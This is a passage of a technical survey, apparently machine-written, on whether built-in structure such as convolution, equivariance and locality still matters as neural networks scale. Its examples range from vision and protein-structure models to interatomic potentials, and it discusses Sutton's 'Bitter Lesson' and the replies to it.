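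Results at smaller scales are still mixed. *Attentive Convolution* (2025) reports a purely convolutional network that outperforms leading transformers when both train only on ImageNet. On the coloured-grid puzzles that CompressARC tackled, however, *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) reports that Vision Transformers beat convolutional U-Nets at all three sizes tested. The U-Nets still did reasonably well, and far better than the one in Liao and Gu's comparison, because they first trained on a large set of other puzzles.

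### Plain perceptrons at scale

A multilayer perceptron has neither patches nor convolutions, so it is a harder test of whether data can replace structure. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, shrank every image to $64 \times 64$ pixels, flattened it into a list of 12,288 numbers and passed the list through fully connected layers.

Without pretraining, the best perceptron scored 75.4% on CIFAR-10 and 31.7% on ImageNet, while a small ResNet scored 93.2% and 69.7%. Bachmann and colleagues then pretrained a larger perceptron on about 12 million images from ImageNet-21k for 800 passes. After fine-tuning, it scored 94.2% on CIFAR-10, slightly more than the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 alone, but only 43.3% on ImageNet. Averaging its predictions over several altered copies of each test image raised these scores to 95.5% and 51.5%.

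Bachmann and colleagues read this as evidence that scale can make up for a lack of inductive bias. The CIFAR-10 result supports this, but on ImageNet the perceptron was 18 points behind a small convolutional ResNet trained on about a tenth as many images. Part of that gap comes from resolution, because the ResNet worked on full-sized images.

The perceptron also depended on a bias introduced through its training data. It was trained on random crops, mirror images and blends of two pictures. Crops and mirror images teach a network that an object's position and left-right orientation rarely matter. Without this augmentation, the CIFAR-10 score of a smaller pretrained perceptron fell from 91.5% to 69.9%. Bachmann and colleagues also found that, for a fixed amount of computation, the best perceptrons use more data and fewer weights than other architectures do, which fits the theorems on how many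 examples fully connected networks need.

### Leading image models in 2025 and 2026

The most widely used general-purpose image models are now Vision Transformers. *RADIO1D* (2026) describes the different uses of two of them. SigLIP2, which was trained on images paired with text, processes images for many models that combine language and vision, including Qwen3-VL. DINOv3, which was trained on images alone, performs best on tasks that need an output for every part of the image, such as segmentation (labelling each pixel) and depth estimation.

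*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 6.7 billion weights, trained mainly on 1.7 billion images selected from 17 billion public Instagram pictures. The model still cuts images into patches of $16 \times 16$ pixels. The 2020 network had to learn the layout of the patch grid from data, but the far larger DINOv3 has it built into its position codes, which give each patch two-dimensional coordinates and make attention depend on the offset between two patches. Training also stretches and shrinks the coordinates at random so that the network works at many resolutions.

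Long training damaged the locality of DINOv3's features. Accuracy on whole images improved throughout, but accuracy on segmentation began to fall after about 200,000 of the first million training steps. The vectors for unrelated patches had become more alike. Siméoni and colleagues repaired this with a penalty on

$$\big\|X_S X_S^{\mathsf T} - X_G X_G^{\mathsf T}\big\|^2,$$

where each row of $X_S$ is the current network's vector for one patch, scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ is the same for an earlier version of the network. The matrix $XX^{\mathsf T}$ lists how similar each patch is to every other. Rotating all the patch vectors together leaves it unchanged, so the features can keep changing as long as the pattern of similarities stays close to the earlier, more local one. Segmentation improved within 10,000 steps. The penalty is a soft bias towards local features, which the designers added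 because more data and more training had made the problem worse.

Another example of symmetry in the training objective comes from NVIDIA. Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, trained one transformer to imitate SigLIP2, DINOv3 and SAM 3, a Meta model that outlines objects named in a text prompt. The three teachers produce faint fixed patterns that depend on a patch's position and not on the picture, and an imitator would normally learn these as well. Ranzinger and colleagues therefore gave the student and each teacher differently shifted crops of the same image and compared only the patches that showed the same spot. The student cannot work out the teachers' patch positions, so it has to match the content. Their comparison of image models includes these scores:

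| Model | Weights | Classifying whole images | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2-g | 1.2 billion | 86.4 | 42.7 |
| DINOv3-7B | 6.7 billion | 85.4 | 55.9 |
| C-RADIOv4-H | 0.6 billion | 86.6 | 55.2 |

All three are Vision Transformers, so the 13-point difference in segmentation between the first two comes mostly from how they were trained. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (July 2026) reports a similar result. A transformer with a billion weights, trained with a focus on the boundaries between objects, estimated depth more accurately on a standard test than DINOv3, which has 6.7 billion weights.

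Locality has also returned as a way to save time. In an image of $72 \times 72$ patches, full attention compares each of the 5,184 patches with all the others. In SAM 3, all but four attention layers work within windows of $24 \times 24$ patches, so they compare each patch with only 576. C-RADIOv4 offers similar windows as an option. Replacing full attention with windows of $8 \times 8$ lowered its larger version's average score on an object-outlining benchmark from 44.7 to 43.7.

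Convolutional networks remain in use where computing power or data are limited. Meta AI's *Introducing DINOv3* offers ConvNeXt versions for on-device use. On a benchmark for detecting changes between remote-sensing images, *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026) found that a DINOv3 ConvNeXt with 198 million weights scored 0.852, while a DINOv3 transformer with 840 million scored 0.833. Even a transformer trained on satellite images scored only 0.830. *ViT-5* (2026), which modernises the plain Vision Transformer, acknowledges that designs with stronger inductive biases often do better on moderate-sized benchmarks.

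### Convolutional structure in the starting weights

To get the data efficiency of a convolution without its limits, a designer can build the convolution's structure into the initial weights, which training can then change if the structure doesn't suit the data. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021) describes an early example of this approach, ConViT, whose attention layers are initialised to perform a convolution, and proposes its own two-phase method.

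Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Initialization for Vision Transformers*, start each attention head close to an impulse filter, which copies the value from one fixed neighbour, such as the patch directly to the left. Any $3 \times 3$ filter is a weighted sum of nine impulse filters, so a layer that starts with a random mixture of impulses can learn whatever filter it needs by adjusting the weights of the sum. Softmax attention can imitate an impulse closely because it tends to pick out one item, but it cannot imitate a filter with negative entries. Zheng and colleagues use the position codes, in place of real images, to choose starting query and key weights that make each head attend to one neighbour.

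Starting this way improved accuracy on small and medium datasets such as CIFAR-10 and Food-101 and left it about the same on ImageNet. A soft bias should behave like this, helping when data are scarce and doing little harm when they are plentiful.

Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) found in *Making Transformers Logical* that structure placed in the query and key weights tends to disappear during training. They instead put it in a separate table of trainable numbers $M$ and add $\log\sigma(M)$ to the attention scores, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. This multiplies each attention weight by $\sigma(M)$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. An entry of 4 multiplies the weight by 0.98, leaving it almost unchanged, while an entry of $-4$ multiplies it by 0.018. A fixed window would multiply the weights of connections outside it by zero.

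They trained a small Vision Transformer with each kind of start:

| Dataset | Ordinary start | Impulse filters in the starting weights | Adjustable table |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.9% | 95.0% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3% | 79.6% | 82.1% |
| ImageNet-100 | 83.5% | 83.5% | 85.8% |

These are the highest scores reached at any point in training, so every column slightly overstates performance. On ImageNet-100, the largest dataset, the table still gave an advantage, but the starting weights did not. Ma and colleagues' plots show that the two methods began with nearly the same attention pattern, but only the table kept it through training.

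A small logic task shows the same difference. The target is the product of two inputs that are each $1$ or $-1$, and the training set leaves out the case $(-1,-1)$. The simpler rule $x_0 + x_1 - 1$ fits the other three cases but gives $-3$ instead of $1$ in the missing one. Networks with the right pattern in their starting weights still learned the simpler rule in all five runs, while networks given the table answered correctly in all five. Whoever made the table had to know already which inputs belong together, which is harder to know for ordinary text than for pixels.

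### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

The best-known case of a leading model that dropped a symmetry is in protein structure prediction. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the second version. Its trunk, a stack of 48 blocks, builds a description of every pair of amino acids, and a structure module turns this into coordinates.

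The structure module is rotation-equivariant. It treats each amino acid $i$ as a rigid piece with position $t_i$ and orientation $R_i$, so a point at $x$ in the piece's own coordinates lies at $R_i x + t_i$ in space. Rotating the protein by $Q$ moves the point to $Q(R_i x + t_i)$ and leaves the distances between points on different pieces unchanged. Attention in the module depends only on these distances and on the pair descriptions. The module then moves each piece by an amount expressed in that piece's own coordinates, so the new positions rotate with the protein.

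Jumper and colleagues tested the distance-based attention by removing it, and accuracy fell only slightly. Accuracy fell much more when they also removed recycling, the practice of feeding the prediction back through the network for refinement. The rest of the network could apparently make up for losing one of the two, but not both.

AlphaFold 3 replaced the structure module with a diffusion module, which starts from random coordinates and removes the noise step by step. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, say they left out equivariance to simplify the architecture. The diffusion module works on raw coordinates and learns about rotation from randomly rotated training structures. This augmentation adds little computation, because the trunk runs once for each training example and the much smaller diffusion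 module then trains on 48 copies with different rotations and noise.

AlphaFold 3 was more accurate on many kinds of molecular complex, but this is weak evidence against equivariance because Abramson and colleagues also changed the trunk, the training data and the range of molecules. The model handles DNA, RNA, ions and drug-like molecules, and rigid pieces designed for amino acids do not suit most of these. A diffusion model also produces a range of possible structures instead of one average.

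Much of the built-in structure remains. The trunk still uses triangle updates, which revise the description of the pair $(i,j)$ using the pairs $(i,k)$ and $(k,j)$ for each remaining element $k$. These updates have the same form as the pairwise colour test for graphs, and they suit distances because the lengths of two sides of a triangle limit the length of the third. Attention between single atoms also covers only atoms that are close together in the sequence.

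Some errors came with the change. Many molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, and only one of them may work as a drug. On a benchmark of small molecules bound to proteins, AlphaFold 3 produced the wrong form 4.4% of the time, even though its input included a reference structure with the correct form. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, who built the open model Boltz-1 with a similar design, later added a procedure that steers each denoising step away from such physically impossible results. The procedure restores part of the missing built-in structure at prediction time, without retraining.

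### Simpler models for molecules and proteins

*Swallowing the Bitter Pill* (Wang, Elhag and colleagues, 2023) presents a model with less built-in structure for generating conformers, the different shapes a small molecule can take as its parts rotate around their bonds. The leading earlier method had 1.6 million weights, kept bond lengths and angles fixed, and varied only the rotations. The new model predicts the coordinates of each atom directly, without rotational equivariance, and its versions have between 13 and 242 million weights. On a standard collection of drug-like molecules, the largest version reproduced about 85% of the reference shapes, compared with about 73% for the earlier method.

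The larger network has 150 times as many weights, so the comparison does not separate the effect of its design from the effect of its size. Its standard transformer parts made it easy to scale, which its designers claim as the advantage of dropping the built-in structure. The model still needs information about which atoms are bonded, and it receives this as a code for each atom that describes its place in the molecule's bond structure.

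*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from the same group at Apple, drops AlphaFold's triangle updates, pair descriptions and equivariant module. It uses ordinary transformer blocks, with random rotations in training, and the team scaled it from 100 million to 3 billion weights. The largest version was competitive with leading methods on standard benchmarks, which is strong evidence that a network can predict protein structures without the specialised layers.

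SimpleFold has other sources of prior knowledge. For each amino acid, it receives features from ESM2, a language model with 3 billion weights trained on millions of protein sequences. It also groups atoms by amino acid. Most importantly, its training data includes about 9 million structures predicted by earlier networks, far more than experiments have determined. Most of these predictions came from AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold, whose structure modules are equivariant, so the built-in geometry of the older models may have reached SimpleFold through its training data.

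### Interatomic potentials with and without rotational symmetry

An interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. Equivariant designs have stayed competitive at this task for longer than in protein folding. Lippmann and Hamprecht note that these designs are still the basis of many leading methods. They stress that the symmetry is guaranteed to hold on unfamiliar inputs, which helps keep long simulations stable.

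The equivariant network eSEN, which had the steepest scaling curve in the molecular study, led a public ranking of crystal-stability predictions when it came out in early 2025. Meta then scaled up the design in *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025), training it on about half a billion structures of molecules, crystals and catalysts. The largest version has 1.4 billion weights but uses only about 50 million for any one structure. It contains many sets of weights and blends them into a single set according to the structure's elements and charge and the type of calculation. Rotation changes none of these, so the blending preserves the symmetry, and it needs to happen only once in a simulation.

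The Orb models, by contrast, have no built-in rotational equivariance. In *Orb-v3*, Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues (2025) report accuracy close to the best with an eighth of the memory and at most a tenth of the delay per prediction. Some versions instead add a penalty on how fast the predicted energy changes as the input begins to rotate, which is zero for a perfectly invariant energy. In the earlier example $x^2 + 1.1y^2$, reducing this penalty would push the 1.1 towards 1.

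Orb, eSEN and UMA all pass messages between nearby atoms, ignore the order in which the atoms are listed and give the same energy wherever the whole system is in space. Their designers disagree only about how to handle rotation, the symmetry that takes the most extra computation.

No single model was best across the comparisons in the previous two sections. The medium-sized eSEN was by far the most accurate on forces in one, but unconstrained networks matched the best equivariant ones in another. A chemist may prefer the faster model for running millions of simulation steps and the equivariant one for accurate forces on an unusual molecule.

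### Data, effort and hardware behind the record

Architectures changed at the same time as access to training data. The Vision Transformer's first successes relied on JFT-300M, a dataset only Google could use, and Siméoni and colleagues note that matching those results without the dataset took substantial effort. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title by comparing two convolutional networks and four transformers on microscope images of cells. Comparisons that pair a pretrained transformer with a convolutional network trained from scratch, or the reverse, can get the ranking wrong.

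Researchers have also put more effort into transformers than into convolutional networks. Smith and colleagues point out that many papers on Vision Transformers compared them with the original ResNet, and that the strongest transformers had used far more computation than any convolutional network. Training methods have since been adapted to transformers. For example, one of DINOv3's training objectives is to predict the content of hidden image patches, which suits a network that already works on patches. A convolutional network built in 2026 would have to compete without several years of similar work on its training methods.

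Chips run some operations faster than others. Dosovitskiy and colleagues explain that earlier attempts to replace convolutions with specialised attention were efficient in theory but hard to run on the hardware of the time. Their plain transformer could reuse fast software written for language models. The doctoral thesis *On the Interplay between Scale and Inductive Bias in Deep Learning* (2025) similarly attributes the spread of transformers in general to their ability to process a whole sequence in parallel, which let researchers train larger networks on more data. On this account, the loss of inductive bias was a side effect of choosing the operation that ran fastest.

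An equivariant network can also fall out of use because it is slow on current chips, and a better implementation, like that of the particle-physics network in the scaling experiments, could bring it back.

Using one architecture for text, images and video also saves work, which gives developers a reason to choose a transformer for images even if a convolutional network would do slightly better. Smith and colleagues accept this as a practical advantage of transformers, though they found no advantage in accuracy.

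Finally, some recent models learned from others. Siméoni and colleagues trained the small ConvNeXt versions of DINOv3 to imitate the 6.7-billion-weight transformer, so the good results of these convolutional networks depend partly on what a transformer learned. C-RADIOv4 learned from three transformers, and SimpleFold learned from the predictions of equivariant networks.

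## The argument over built-in and learned structure

The title of *Swallowing the Bitter Pill*, the paper on molecular shapes, alludes to Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which has shaped this debate since it appeared. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its own actions, argued that general methods that use ever more computation beat methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of the problem. On this view, researchers should give AI systems ways to discover structure instead of building it in.

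### The premises and the cases

The argument has four premises:

1. The cost of computation falls exponentially, so massively more of it becomes available within slightly more time than a typical research project takes.
2. Building in knowledge of the problem always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run, methods with built-in knowledge stop improving and even hold back progress, because they take up researchers' time and make it harder to use more computation.
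4. Breakthroughs come from search and learning, the two kinds of method that can use any amount of computation.

Sutton supports these premises with examples from four fields:

| Field | What researchers built in | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game | Massive, deep search, which beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge and special features of the game | Search combined with learning from self-play, about 20 years later |
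| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, and later deep learning |
| Vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed features | Deep networks with convolution and some invariances |

The third premise matters most, because cheaper compute does not by itself remove the advantage of a built-in assumption. Suppose the assumption halves a network's error, and the compute exponent is 0.25 with or without it. A network without the assumption needs 16 times the compute to catch up, which takes eight years if the price of compute halves every two years. But by then the first network can also use 16 times the compute, so its error is still half as large. The second network overtakes it only if the assumption stops the error from falling below some level, lowers the compute exponent or makes the network run badly on the available hardware.

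### How much the history proves

Sutton chose cases that illustrate the lesson and did not count the general methods that failed or the built-in assumptions that lasted. The winning systems in his cases usually had more computation as well as less built-in knowledge, so they do not show how much each difference contributed. Sutton could reply that using more computation is what makes a method general. That may explain why the older chess programs lost, but it does not show how well a structured method would do with the same resources. Smith and colleagues made roughly that comparison in image recognition and found no clear gap between convolutional networks and transformers.

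It is also hard to say which methods count as general, and if people call a method general only after it has won, no result can count against the lesson. Hidden Markov models, the statistical models that won in speech recognition, assume that each hidden state depends only on the one before it. Battaglia and colleagues cite the same models as a success for built-in structure, because this assumption matches how many real processes unfold. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go and chess from self-play, used convolutional networks and started with the rules of each game.

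Data or feedback was easy to obtain in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. A chess or Go program can generate its own games, and people have recorded enormous amounts of speech and images. These cases provide little evidence about fields where each example requires a laboratory experiment.

The encyclopedia entry *Bitter lesson* describes two later studies that support Sutton. One examined 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference and found strong adherence to the lesson's principles. This is evidence of what researchers chose to do, but the alternatives might have worked as well. The other found that, in reinforcement learning, general techniques for stabilising training did much better than techniques designed specifically for the field. This is stronger evidence because it comes from experiments across a variety of environments, but it concerns training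 methods more than symmetry.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called the lesson an empirical observation about one 70-year period that need not apply to the next 70.

### Human heuristics and exact symmetries

Sutton's essay is ambiguous about symmetry. He lists symmetries, along with space and objects, among the things researchers should not build in. But he also credits modern vision networks with using "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances".

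The lesson applies most clearly to rules of thumb. A chess program might count a rook as worth five pawns. This rule summarises human experience but is wrong in some positions, so a program that must obey it will eventually stop improving. By contrast, renumbering the atoms of a molecule never changes its energy. Because this rule has no exceptions, building it into a network cannot create an error floor, however large the network is. Building it into a transformer also adds no computation.

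Rotational symmetry is exact for an isolated molecule, but the layers that enforce it are often slow and complicated. Sutton's warning that built-in knowledge complicates a method applies here, and AlphaFold 3's designers dropped equivariance for simplicity.

Sutton now takes a stricter position than he did in the essay's remark about convolution. *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton* (Hu, 2026) reported in July 2026 on a speech in Shanghai in which he described three-dimensional space and the laws of physics as mere contents of this particular world. He wants AI systems to discover such things from experience. This makes sense for someone trying to build an agent that could learn in any world, but a chemist who needs to calculate the forces on a molecule does not need a network that could also learn different laws of physics.

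### The human work inside the winning systems

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), pointing out that people designed convolutional networks to handle objects that can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks argued that making a network learn this from data would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. As an example of missing structure, Brooks described a network trained for autonomous driving that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they can recognise the sign's red paint in almost any light.

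Brooks expected the usual answer, that a larger training set would fix such errors, and called it "sleight of hand". People would still have to collect the images, write the labels and choose the architecture, so their knowledge would only enter the system in a different place.

Sutton's side can fairly reply that human work on a general method can be reused, while work on chess heuristics helps only with chess. The transformer began as a language model, and with small changes it now processes images and molecules. Later results also weaken the claim about cost, since Vision Transformers worked well without most of the structure of a convolution once they had enough images. Fully connected networks support Brooks better, because they stayed far behind on ImageNet even with pretraining.

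Brooks's other main objection was to Sutton's premise that computation would keep getting cheaper. Some chip designers had reported that the time for computing power on a single chip to double was stretching from one year to twenty. Brooks also compared the 2,500 watts that a self-driving car's computers use with the 20 watts of a human brain. Training runs have nevertheless kept growing, partly because developers bought more chips. Sutton's conclusion can still hold for those who can afford this, but his argument then depends on spending as well as on falling prices. For anyone with a fixed budget, Brooks's proposal to compare the total cost of each solution, including energy and human effort, is more useful.

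The practical problem is to build in knowledge that rules out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Brooks's essay.

### New combinations of known parts

Battaglia and colleagues defend built-in structure for a different reason. They argue that human intelligence depends on combining known parts in new ways. For example, someone who knows how to fly to a city and how to order in an Indian restaurant can plan an Indian meal in a city they have never visited. They call this ability combinatorial generalisation, and they think it requires relational structure, meaning built-in entities and relations between them.

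Graph networks show how built-in structure could help a model generalise. A message-passing network learns one rule for how one planet affects another and applies it to every ordered pair. Three planets form six such pairs and nine form 72, but the rule and its weights stay the same, so a network that has learned the correct rule from three planets can be run on nine.

They also accept much of Sutton's case. They write that cheap data and computation made it rational to trade data efficiency for flexibility, and that neural networks translate well without explicit grammar. They therefore reject the choice between hand-engineering and learning everything from data, and propose building in the entities and relations while letting the network learn the rules.

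Large language models are the main evidence that this structure is not essential. They have no built-in list of objects and relations, yet by 2025 they had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must combine familiar techniques in unfamiliar ways. The argument for built-in structure is stronger for problems that grow in size. In the state-tracking experiments of Ebrahimi and colleagues, recurrent networks applied a learned step to sequences twice as long as those in training, while the transformers failed to do so.

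*Achieving AGI Intelligently*, an essay in favour of structure, suggests that language models have acquired structure from outside the network, since written chains of reasoning and the software around AI agents both divide problems into parts. The essay accepts that scaling alone could reach human-level AI with unlimited energy and data, but argues that both are limited. It compares current networks to a table of every planet's position at every moment, which Kepler replaced with ellipses and Newton with a few laws. However, its ranking of three kinds of AI on three kinds of task rests on the writer's judgement, not experiments.

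### Patterns that need no help

The history of language models also contains a puzzle for supporters of built-in structure, which Hill (2024) described in *The Bittersweet Lesson*. In most languages, words usually depend on nearby words. The most common distance between two dependent words is one, and the median is one or two. Recurrent networks favour short distances, which suits language, while transformers have no built-in preference for any distance. Transformers still replaced recurrent networks as the dominant language models.

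Hill argues that common patterns are easy to learn without help because the training data contains so many examples of them. A bias towards them therefore gains little, and it makes rare long-distance dependencies harder to learn. Hill concludes that researchers should not build in patterns they can easily find in the data, because the network will find them too. They should choose structure that helps a network scale, learn or search. In Hill's view, the transformer's structure helps with all three. Its attention layers run in parallel on modern chips, and they let the network search many possible meanings of a word at once, such as the 34 dictionary senses of "like". Its skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, help even the lowest layers of a deep network to learn.

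This reasoning does not carry over easily to symmetry. A symmetry applies to rare inputs as well as common ones, and networks that learned it from data are least reliable on rare inputs. The history has also become less one-sided since Hill wrote, because many language models now use recurrent layers in place of most of their attention layers. These new recurrent layers also fit Hill's advice, since they can run in parallel during training.

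### When each answer takes a week to check

A newer reply concerns the speed of feedback. *The FIL Hypothesis* (Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) observes that the best-known successes of learning came from tasks where a computer can check an answer in under a second. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on about 4.9 million games. In science, checking an answer may mean running a chemical synthesis. A million checks take about 12 days at one second each, 114 years at one hour each, and 19,000 years at one week each.

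These totals assume that the checks run one after another. With $k$ checks running in parallel, a time budget $B$ and a time $\tau$ per check, the number of attempts is $M = kB/\tau$. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^{M}.$$

For example, ten laboratories that each need a week per attempt can make 520 attempts in a year. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, their chance of finding a solution is about 41%. If knowledge of chemistry raises the success rate to one in 100, the chance is over 99%. If each attempt took only a second, they would almost certainly succeed within a day with or without that knowledge. Knowledge therefore helps much more when attempts are scarce.

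The formula also shows that running more checks in parallel would shorten the work. A thousand laboratories would reduce the 114 years to about six weeks, but few fields have that many available.

Rozanov and colleagues tested the idea on writing fast programs for graphics processors, where each check takes minutes. They gave language models extra instructions for whichever stage had failed, such as compiling the program or producing correct output. All six models wrote correct programs more often. One model with 30 billion weights improved from 2% correct to 12%.

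The experiment is weak evidence about architecture because the added knowledge was in the prompts. A control experiment also gives some support to Sutton's view. A version of the same model with extra training on code scored 22% without the special instructions and 23% with them. The extra data from a related task gave nearly all the benefit of the expert advice, along with further gains. Rozanov and colleagues interpret this as confirming that inductive biases matter most when data is scarce. The result also suggests that, where feedback is slow, a model could first learn from a related task with plentiful data, if one exists. SimpleFold used a similar approach when it trained on millions of protein structures predicted by earlier networks.

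### Whether language models fit the lesson

Sutton is not sure that large language models are the best confirmation of his essay, though many people regard them that way. In the interview with Patel, he agreed that they use massive computation but pointed out that they also contain a great deal of human knowledge in the form of text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and lost to one that didn't.

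Patel proposed starting with language models and then training them by trial and error. Sutton replied that in every past case researchers could also have started from human knowledge and then scaled up, but in practice they became locked into the original approach. In a later episode, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argued that imitating text and learning from experience complement each other, and compared training text to fossil fuels, which are not renewable but did not lead civilisation to a dead end.

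Developers have already moved in the direction Patel described. DeepSeek-R1, a language model developed in China, was trained by reinforcement learning on about 5 million problems whose answers a computer could check. Sutton considers mathematics a special case, because a computer can work out the consequences of each step, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned.

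By 2026 Sutton had founded the company Oak Lab with the researcher Khurram Javed. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimated that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. Oak Lab aims to build a system with a trillion weights that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, the figure Brooks gave for the brain's power use. Sutton's design has not yet been built in full, and Hu reported his estimate that human-level AI might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years. Language models keep improving in the meantime, so the prediction that experience-based systems will overtake them remains untested.

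Language models support a narrower claim about architecture than Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" makes. Their designers built in almost nothing about grammar, and the models learned it from text. The models still rely on human knowledge, which Sutton objects to, but they get it from training data, so it grows with scale until the text runs out. "The Bitter Lesson" drew its examples from knowledge that researchers wrote into programs by hand, which does not grow in this way.

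### A shared preference for simplicity

In the interview with Patel, Sutton also said that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalise well, and that researchers found the designs of networks that do by trial and error. If this is right, every successful general method still contains human choices. Goldblum and colleagues agree that architecture matters more than the optimiser, but they argue that one set of choices works for most real problems.

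One argument in this debate uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No-free-lunch theorems average over all possible datasets, and nearly all of these look random and have no short description, so they contain no pattern to learn. Real datasets are far more compressible. If networks are also biased towards functions with short descriptions, a single architecture can succeed in many fields.

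A short description also limits how badly a function can mislead. There are at most $2^K$ functions with descriptions of $K$ bits, so few of them can fit the training data by luck. For a function of $K$ bits that fits $n$ examples, with 99% probability,

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2 + \ln 100}{2n}}.$$

With 20,000 examples, the last term is about 4 percentage points for a 100-bit function and 13 points for a 1,000-bit one. The number of weights in the network does not appear in the formula.

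Goldblum and colleagues tested whether neural networks have a preference for simplicity. They turned rows of tables, including data on airline delays, into images with one pixel per column and trained small convolutional networks on them. The networks did well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated, and the networks' low complexity explained most of that success. The researchers also gave versions of GPT-3 number sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which follows the rule $(2+i)\times i$. The probability the models assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its rule became more complex, and the preference for simple sequences was stronger in the largest version than in the smallest.

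Goldblum and colleagues also considered whether choosing an architecture needs human judgement. One of 100 million candidates can be specified in 27 bits, so a test on 20,000 held-out examples would overestimate the winner's accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points. (They give a looser figure of 3.4.) They acknowledge that nobody would train 100 million networks, but the calculation shows that overfitting to the held-out examples is not what stands in the way of automatic selection.

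However, a function with a short program is not necessarily easy for a given network. A few lines of code can track the reorderings of five items, but transformers struggled to learn that task. Goldblum and colleagues explain that a transformer does a limited amount of computation for each input and so cannot carry out many simple algorithms. Complexity also depends on the programming language used to measure it. In *Relativity wasn't in the training set*, the slides for a 2025 talk, the physicist Miles Cranmer goes further and claims that when scientists call an idea simple, they really mean that it is useful. If so, a preference for simplicity reflects what has worked before, and it may be less reliable in a new field.

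### Using a symmetry without depending on it

Symmetry is one way for a function to be simple. In the first section's example of yes/no functions of four bits, describing an arbitrary function takes 16 bits, one for each input, while describing an order-blind function takes only five. Adding one bit to indicate which kind of description follows brings the lengths to 17 and 6 bits. Suppose a learner gives every description of $K$ bits a weight of $2^{-K}$. After five examples, one for each number of ones, a single order-blind description still fits, with weight $1/64$. The 2,048 general descriptions that fit also have a total weight of $1/64$, so the learner gives the two kinds of description equal weight.

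Each further example that agrees with the symmetry halves the weight of the general descriptions. After five more, the odds in favour of the order-blind function are 32 to 1. If an example contradicts the symmetry, the learner discards all the order-blind descriptions and continues with the general ones. On the task "the first bit is a one", a strictly order-blind learner can get at most 11 of the 16 inputs right, but this learner gets all 16 right once it has seen them.

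Wilson recommends the same approach for large networks, which is to allow every function that might describe the data and add a preference for some of them. In one test, Wilson fitted polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15 to data from three functions of different complexity. Wilson also fitted a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty that was larger for higher powers, and it matched or outperformed the other two at every sample size.

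Residual pathway priors, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in 2021, apply this idea to symmetry. Each layer adds an equivariant part to an unconstrained part, and training discourages the unconstrained part from growing. A function of two inputs shows how this works. Write its weights as $s + r$ and $s - r$, so that the order of the inputs matters only if $r$ is not zero. The function $3x_1 + x_2$ has $s = 2$ and $r = 1$. Training then adds a penalty $\lambda r^2$ to the total squared error. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1, the penalty shrinks the best-fitting value $\hat r$ to

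$$r = \hat r\,\frac{2n}{2n+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 20$, the fitted value is half of $\hat r$ after ten examples and 99% of it after 1,000. When data is scarce, the penalty therefore suppresses $\hat r$, which is only noise if the order does not matter. Enough data overcomes the penalty, so the model can still learn an effect of order if there is one.

Wilson reports that networks of this kind did as well on molecules as networks with exact rotational symmetry, and became almost perfectly equivariant after training on very little data. When the symmetry was only approximate or missing, they did much better than networks that enforced exact symmetry.

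For linear maps, a soft bias can beat both of the hard alternatives. In the setting of Mohammad and colleagues, let $\varepsilon^2$ be the squared size of the symmetry violation and $v$ the error that comes from estimating the extra weights of an unconstrained layer. Apart from the error that both layers share, the symmetric layer has error $\varepsilon^2$ and the unconstrained one has error $v$. Shrinking the unconstrained layer towards the symmetry by the best amount gives

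$$\frac{\varepsilon^2 v}{\varepsilon^2 + v},$$

which is smaller than either. In their example with a crossover at 3,300 examples, both hard options have an error of 0.010 at that point and the soft one has 0.005. At a tenth or ten times as many examples, the soft option is only about 9% better than the better of the two. This is compatible with their finding that partial weight sharing did not help, because they freed some weights completely and left the others tied, while a penalty frees all of them a little.

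The best amount of shrinkage depends on the size of the violation, so a designer has to estimate the violation or tune the shrinkage on held-out data. A soft bias also loses the savings in memory and computation that come from weight sharing. These savings are very large in the patch layer of a Vision Transformer, and a penalty that only pushed the weights towards sharing would recover none of them. For rotation, however, an ordinary network trained on rotated copies often runs faster than an equivariant one.

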